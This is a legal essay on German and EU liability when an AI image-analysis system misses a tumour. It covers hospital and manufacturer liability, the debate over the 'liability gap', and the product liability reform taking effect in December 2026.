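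If the hospital never told the patient with the tumour about the system, it breached its duty to inform, provided the method was new. But "Robodoc" suggests that this breach may not be enough for the patient to win. If the doctors had warned that any reading of a scan can miss a small tumour, the hospital could argue that this known risk had materialised, whether a person or a machine read the scan. The patient would answer that a machine's unexplained mistake is a different kind of risk. The 2006 ruling does not settle this, because the robot in that case made no decisions of its own.

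### The presumption for controllable risks

Patients have trouble proving that a hospital made an error, so the presumption in § 630h(1) for fully controllable risks, which normally covers medical equipment, would help them.

Katzenmeier nevertheless thinks that the presumption doesn't apply here, because the hospital would have to control the system fully in the particular situation, and the system's autonomy rules this out. Controlling whether and how staff use the system isn't enough. The presumption still covers failures that the hospital could have avoided. For example, if a faulty cable had corrupted the scan before the analysis, the patient could probably rely on the presumption.

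Katzenmeier notes that Oliver Brand, who wrote a 2019 MedR article on robotics in medicine and care, takes the opposite view. Eichelberger is closer to Katzenmeier but more cautious, calling the premise of full control "at least doubtful" for AI. Katzenmeier's reading follows the wording of the statute more closely, but it has the awkward consequence that the less a hospital can control the machine it has chosen, the less it has to explain in court, while the patient, who had no influence on the choice, must prove the error. The old reason for the presumption, that the patient's illness has nothing to do with a broken machine, applies just as well to a system that fails to detect what it was bought to detect.

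### Can a machine be an assistant?

If a human radiologist had carelessly missed the tumour, the hospital would have to pay under § 278 even if it had done nothing wrong itself. Gunther Teubner, in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), wants to apply this rule by analogy to autonomous systems, treating them as "digital" contractual assistants. As Katzenmeier summarises the argument, hospitals that use machines should not be better off than hospitals that employ people. Philipp Hacker supports the analogy for fully autonomous systems.

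Katzenmeier rejects it. AI systems have no legal capacity, so they can't hold rights or duties. More importantly for him, § 278 passes on the assistant's *fault*, and a system can't be at fault. German courts judge carelessness by an objective standard, but he insists that fault still involves some personal blame, which makes no sense for software. Teubner's point about equal treatment is still hard to answer, because a hospital that replaced a careless radiologist with an equally unreliable program would escape a liability that its patients could rely on before.

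Katzenmeier looks for an answer in tort law. For liability under § 831, the assistant must have acted unlawfully but, by the rule's wording, need not have been at fault. He reports that philosophers of information do not yet ascribe full responsibility to autonomous systems, only a weaker "accountability". In legal terms, he says, a system can act unlawfully but not culpably, and so can count as a mechanical assistant in tort.

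Renate Schaub and Brand deny that a machine can act unlawfully. Tobias Voigt doubts the construction because AI is not a legal subject. Katzenmeier answers Voigt's objection by pointing out that one model for § 831 was the liability of the Roman head of a household for harm done by his slaves, who had no legal capacity either. The parallel shows that the law can make one party answer for another who has no rights or duties, but not that software can break a rule, because a slave could understand a prohibition. The German Jurists' Conference of 2022, like Katzenmeier, accepted the idea of a mechanical assistant.

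Some writers prefer to compare AI with animals. Under § 833, the keeper of an animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, but the keeper of a working animal, such as a farmer's cow, can escape liability by proving proper care. Katzenmeier rules out extending the strict rule to AI by analogy, because German courts accept strict liability only where parliament has expressly ordered it. An analogy to working animals would be possible, but he finds it unsuitable because animals react by instinct, whereas autonomous systems choose between options within a certain range and so resemble human assistants more. Brand proposes that parliament add a separate § 833a to the code. For the patient with the tumour, the choice of analogy changes little at present, because a careful hospital escapes liability under either rule.

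### Abolishing exculpation

Katzenmeier himself says that the weak point of his solution is that the hospital can escape liability through exculpation. It can show that it bought a well-tested system, trained its staff and monitored the results. Since it had no influence on the particular decision, it will usually succeed. The patient then gets nothing from the hospital and can only try to prove a claim against the system's maker.

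Many experts call this a "liability gap". Katzenmeier thinks the term is misleading because it suggests that every injury must entitle someone to compensation. Teubner finds it merciless to let people bear their own losses when the harm comes from digital technology.

Katzenmeier nevertheless wants parliament to close much of the gap. In the conclusion of the 2024 chapter, he calls for deleting exculpation from § 831. His reason, given in a footnote, is that exculpation is wrong even for human assistants, who are liable themselves. A patient injured by a careless nurse can at least sue the nurse, but not an image-analysis program.

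With this change, the hospital would have to pay for the missed tumour even if it had done everything right. It is not obvious how this fits Katzenmeier's long defence of fault. Part of the answer is that § 278 already makes hospitals liable in contract for their staff even when the hospitals themselves are not at fault, so the reform would bring tort into line with contract. His main argument against strict liability for doctors, that the danger usually comes from the patient's illness, also has less force here, because the danger of an unpredictable program comes from the hospital's decision to use it. Katzenmeier mentions, as grounds for holding users liable, that they benefit from the system and decide when, where and how to use it. A radiologist employed by the hospital would still pay only for personal carelessness, because the hospital is the principal.

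But the parallel with human staff is incomplete. When a hospital is liable for a careless nurse under § 278, the nurse was at fault, whereas under the reformed § 831 the hospital could have to pay even if nobody was. Katzenmeier still speaks of presumed fault in selection and supervision, but if the hospital may not rebut the presumption, its care makes no difference. In substance this is liability without fault, and for the user it comes close to the result he rejected in Zech's reading of current law.

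This liability differs from strict liability because it requires that the system acted unlawfully, but Katzenmeier doesn't specify how a court should test this for a program that reads scans. If every missed tumour counts as unlawful, the hospital in effect insures its patients against the system's errors. If the court asks whether a comparable system would have found the tumour, a test he considers for defective products, the hospital pays only when its system fell short of that standard. The second reading fits his work much better because it preserves the principle that doctors and hospitals should not pay for bad luck.

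Even on that reading, a radiologist who runs a private practice would be the system's principal and would have to pay personally for its substandard result, despite not being at fault. Such a doctor might prefer not to use the system, but would then have to justify that choice if the system was safer than the unaided eye.

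## The liability of manufacturers and the reform of product liability

If the hospital and its radiologist took proper care, the patient whose tumour the system missed has to turn to the system's manufacturer. The patient could also sue programmers, data suppliers or network operators, but the manufacturer is the obvious defendant. According to Katzenmeier, EU and German medical device law contains no special liability rules. The patient therefore depends on the Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz), which covers products of all kinds, and on general tort law.

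Germany is about to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989 with a new act that takes effect on 9 December 2026. According to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), an article on the draft, the new act applies only to products that reach the market from that day on. A court would judge a system that a hospital bought in 2024 under the old act, so Katzenmeier's analysis of that act will stay useful for years.

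### The act of 1989

A patient's claim over AI can fail at several points under the old act, even though the act seems to suit patients because it requires a defect but no carelessness.

The act defines a product as a movable thing, and lawyers disagree about whether this includes downloaded software. Jürgen Oechsler, who wrote on the act in a commentary on the civil code, excludes such software because it has no physical form. Katzenmeier, Gerhard Wagner and Gerald Spindler include it, and Spindler stresses the act's protective purpose. Their view is more sensible, since a patient's rights should hardly depend on whether the hospital received the program on a disk or over the internet.

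A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect, and nobody can expect an AI system to find every tumour. A court could compare the system with a careful radiologist, but people and machines make different mistakes. A program may overlook a shadow that a student would spot, even if it finds others that no radiologist would notice. Katzenmeier therefore considers comparing the system with similar AI systems, as an expert group of the European Commission proposed in 2019. This test works only if similar systems exist. If they all miss small tumours, none of them would count as defective. Katzenmeier leaves the details to the courts and admits that new technology makes it harder for a standard to form.

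The patient must then prove the defect. Finding a fault in an AI system takes far more work than examining a broken hip implant. The fault may lie in the control algorithm, the design of the neural network or a gap in the training data. Hospitals also connect these systems to other systems and data sources. If the hospital's archive software had damaged the scan before the analysis, the patient might be suing the wrong company. Even after proving a defect, the patient would have to show that treatment would have gone better if the system had found the tumour in time.

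Two defences also help makers of AI. A maker is not liable if the product had no defect when it reached the market, which can protect the maker of a system that keeps learning in the hospital and develops a fault there. A maker is also not liable if nobody could have detected the defect at that time. Some writers conclude that the act exempts makers from liability for AI's distinctive risk, its unforeseeable behaviour. Gunther Teubner objects that the makers programmed this unpredictability into the system, and Herbert Zech calls it a design defect. They have the better argument, because a maker who can't foresee a particular mistake still knows that the system will make some.

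### Duties after the sale

In tort, § 823 of the civil code requires manufacturers to watch for previously unrecognised dangers after the sale, and to warn users or recall the product if necessary. Katzenmeier thinks the manufacturer of an autonomous system must, as well as following published reports, check how the system learns and examine the underlying data where access and data protection law allow. The duty to monitor extends to dangers that arise only in combination with other companies' products, as the Federal Court of Justice held in a case about a Honda motorcycle fitted with another firm's fairing.

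If other hospitals had told the maker that its system overlooked small tumours, and the maker had neither warned anyone nor corrected the fault, the patient would have a good claim. The courts presume that the maker was at fault, a rule they developed in the 1960s in a case about a vaccine that killed a farmer's hens. But the maker can rebut this presumption, and Katzenmeier expects it to do so successfully if the system's mistake was unforeseeable and unavoidable. The patient's claim against the maker would then fail for the same reason as the claim against the hospital.

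### The dispute over the "liability gap"

A patient can thus suffer serious harm from a machine's mistake and have no enforceable claim against anyone. Katzenmeier objects to calling this a gap on the basis of the old maxim *casum sentit dominus*, by which an accidental loss stays with the person it hits. In his view, liability law exists to define when someone else must pay. He recognises two reasons for shifting a loss to another person: that person caused it unlawfully and through their own fault, or is responsible for a special danger. If neither applies, he argues, the patient goes uncompensated by design, and calling this a "gap" presents a demand for new liability as a description of existing law.

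Teubner finds the maxim merciless and wants to make the technical world more human again. Katzenmeier notes his biting criticism of current liability doctrine. Teubner's complaint is strong because the patient's loss, unlike the tumour, is not an accident of nature. A company built the system and sold it for profit, and a hospital chose to use it.

Katzenmeier is right that harm alone doesn't show who should pay. But one could use his second reason for shifting a loss, special danger, to support Teubner's side by arguing that software whose decisions nobody can foresee is such a danger. Both sides think the old law handles these cases badly, but they disagree about what would justify changing it.

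### Liability for defects or strict liability

Wagner, Zech and the German Jurists' Conference of 2022 favour strict liability. In Wagner's version, as Katzenmeier describes it, the manufacturer would have to pay whenever the "digital danger" typical of such systems caused harm. Katzenmeier concedes that this would remove every difficulty with proving a defect, because the patient would not need to prove one.

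Katzenmeier distinguishes such strict liability from the liability for defects in the 1989 act, because putting a *defective* product on the market is objectively wrong even if nobody was careless. If one system misses a tumour that comparable systems would have found, and another misses a tumour that no system on the market could have found, both makers pay under strict liability. Under liability for defects, only the maker of the first system pays if the court compares each system with its rivals.

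One of Katzenmeier's several objections to strict liability is that Germany can't introduce it for manufacturers on its own, because the EU product liability directive sets the rules for all member states. This is a good reason to make the proposal at EU level, but it has little bearing on whether the proposal is sound.

He also fears that strict liability would slow innovation, since companies would have to pay even when they had acted lawfully. He gives no figures for this, and Germans still drive even though the keepers of cars are strictly liable. But strict liability would create a particular problem in medicine, because a radiologist pays only for careless mistakes, whereas the maker of a program would pay for all of its mistakes, including those no radiologist could have avoided. A program that missed half as many tumours as a radiologist could therefore cost more in damages. The maker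 would pass this cost on to hospitals, and some of them might keep using the less safe method.

Katzenmeier bases his objection about the nature of the risk on Teubner, his opponent on the liability gap. Strict liability suits things that are dangerous in themselves. Teubner argues that the danger with AI is more that a computer works as built and makes a wrong decision than that it breaks down. On this view, the principal is liable because the algorithm they use for their own benefit behaved unlawfully. This explains why a court should ask whether the system did something wrong, but it also raises again the hard question of what counts as wrong for a program that reads scans.

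Katzenmeier proposes keeping no-fault liability but reversing the burden of proving a defect. The manufacturer would have to prove that the system was not defective, so the patient would no longer have to find the flaw in the training data. The manufacturer is much better placed to provide this proof because it has the data and the test results. The old directive puts the burden on the injured person, and only the EU could change that. In tort law, German courts could reverse the burden themselves, and Katzenmeier urges them to do so for digital products if legislators remain inactive.

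He also wants to make causation easier to prove, because patients have no influence on how hospitals and companies connect their systems. He and Tobias Voigt have argued that courts could already borrow a rule from the German Medicines Act, under which a court presumes that a drug caused the harm if it was capable of doing so in the particular case. Since makers can update a system long after the sale, he wants them to remain responsible for it after it reaches the market.

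Katzenmeier's position is closer to strict liability than his criticism suggests. The Jurists' Conference also supported reversing the burden of proof, and Wagner asks for this as a minimum if strict liability isn't introduced. A manufacturer that can't explain why its system missed a tumour will often be unable to prove that the system was sound, and would then have to pay. The proposals differ mainly when the manufacturer can show that its system was as good as anyone could expect. Katzenmeier would then leave the loss with the patient, which follows from his long-held view that nobody should pay for another person's bad luck, though Teubner's complaint is hardest to answer here.

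### Other candidates for the bill

Patients usually know which hospital treated them but not which company supplied the faulty component. Lawmakers could therefore let them claim from the hospital first and have the hospital's insurer recover the money from the maker. German road traffic law works this way, and the Jurists' Conference of 2022 favoured it as a model for AI. Wagner points out that this route costs more to administer. Katzenmeier would divide the risk between user and maker by weighing who controls it, who benefits from the system and to whom the harm can fairly be attributed, but he offers no formula.

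Some writers proposed making the AI system itself liable, as an "electronic person". The idea has been in the German literature since at least 2008, and the European Parliament took it up in 2017, but the Commission's expert group, Wagner and the Jurists' Conference have all rejected it. A program owns nothing, so somebody would have to give it money or insurance before a patient could collect anything, and it is simpler to hold that person liable directly. An electronic person with little money could also protect its maker from larger claims. In the June 2026 slides *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation*, van Hövell still lists the idea as one for the future, in connection with data protection, but calls it half-baked.

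Insurance is the more serious alternative. Zech would consider a scheme like Germany's statutory accident insurance as AI systems become more interconnected, and Ruth Janal has considered one for fields such as medical technology. Under Germany's scheme, employers pay contributions, and injured workers normally claim from the insurer instead of suing the employer. A patient with a similar claim wouldn't have to find out whether the image-analysis program, the archive or the network had failed. The other option is a fund that supplements liability, like the one Dieter Hart proposed for patients generally.

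Katzenmeier sees these advantages and says that the problems with AI may prompt thought about a change of system. But he also says that nobody has settled who would finance it and that it is hard to define which injuries such a scheme should cover. He repeats his old concern that collective schemes weaken prevention. This concern may be even more justified for software. A careful doctor protects only their own patients, whereas a maker who corrects a fault can protect patients in every hospital that installs the update, so the maker's incentive to look for faults matters a great deal.

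### The new rules of December 2026

When Katzenmeier wrote his chapter, two European Commission proposals from September 2022 were pending. One, for an AI Liability Directive, would have helped injured people prove fault-based claims but, as he noted, would not have created a new ground of liability. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The other became the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026.

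Germany has met the deadline. The federal government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 19 December 2025. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the Bundestag passed the act on 8 October 2026, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

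The new act settles the dispute about software in Katzenmeier's favour. According to Van Hövell's slides on the government's draft, all software counts as a product, including AI systems and cloud services. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to learn after the sale and its foreseeable interaction with other devices. The adopted act probably differs little on these points, since the directive leaves member states little freedom.

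Makers are also responsible for longer, as Katzenmeier had demanded. Januschewsky writes that faulty updates and missing security updates can lead to liability for as long as the maker controls the software. The directive keeps the defence for undetectable defects, but the defence also depends on what science could have revealed while the product was still under the maker's control. A maker who can still update its system therefore can't rely only on what was known on the day of sale.

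The EU did not adopt strict liability, so manufacturers are still liable only for defective products, as Katzenmeier wanted. He had also proposed reversing the burden of proof, but under the directive patients must in principle still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, though they get considerable help in doing so.

According to van Hövell, a patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose internal documents, safety files or even code. The court presumes a defect if the maker refuses, if the maker broke a binding safety rule, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury. The rule on malfunctions probably won't help the patient with the tumour, because a system that overlooks one small shadow appears to be working normally. Disclosure is more promising, because the patient's lawyer could now obtain any company tests showing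 that the system was poor at finding small tumours.

A further rule covers "black box" cases. If the product is so complex that the patient can't prove the defect or the causal link precisely, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The directive's recitals mention the link between a medicine and a later illness as an example of such difficulty, so a court could probably also apply the rule to whether earlier treatment would have helped. The maker can still rebut the presumption.

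The act also removes the €85 million cap on a manufacturer's liability for personal injuries. Under the old act, the cap applied to all injuries from identical products with the same defect combined. This could have mattered for AI, since hundreds of hospitals may use the same program and receive the same wrong results.

Business associations have been wary of the reform. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), its statement on the bill, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) called for procedural fairness in the disclosure rules. The medical technology association BVMed (2026) warned in a presentation that collective lawsuits are becoming easier to bring and that more outside investors are paying for litigation. How much manufacturers' costs will rise depends on the courts. Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*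 that judges still have to work out when a software error justifies a claim.

The new act creates an odd difference between two claims over the same missed tumour. A patient suing the maker of an AI system may succeed if the system's defect probably made the illness worse. A patient suing a hospital whose radiologist carelessly relied on the system must normally still prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, unless the error was gross. In the spring of 2026 Katzenmeier defended this standard for doctors, although he had called for easier proof against the makers of AI because patients can't see or influence how AI systems are connected. But a patient under anaesthetic can't see or influence what the surgeon does either, so the Greens could use the new act to argue for lowering the standard in claims against doctors too.
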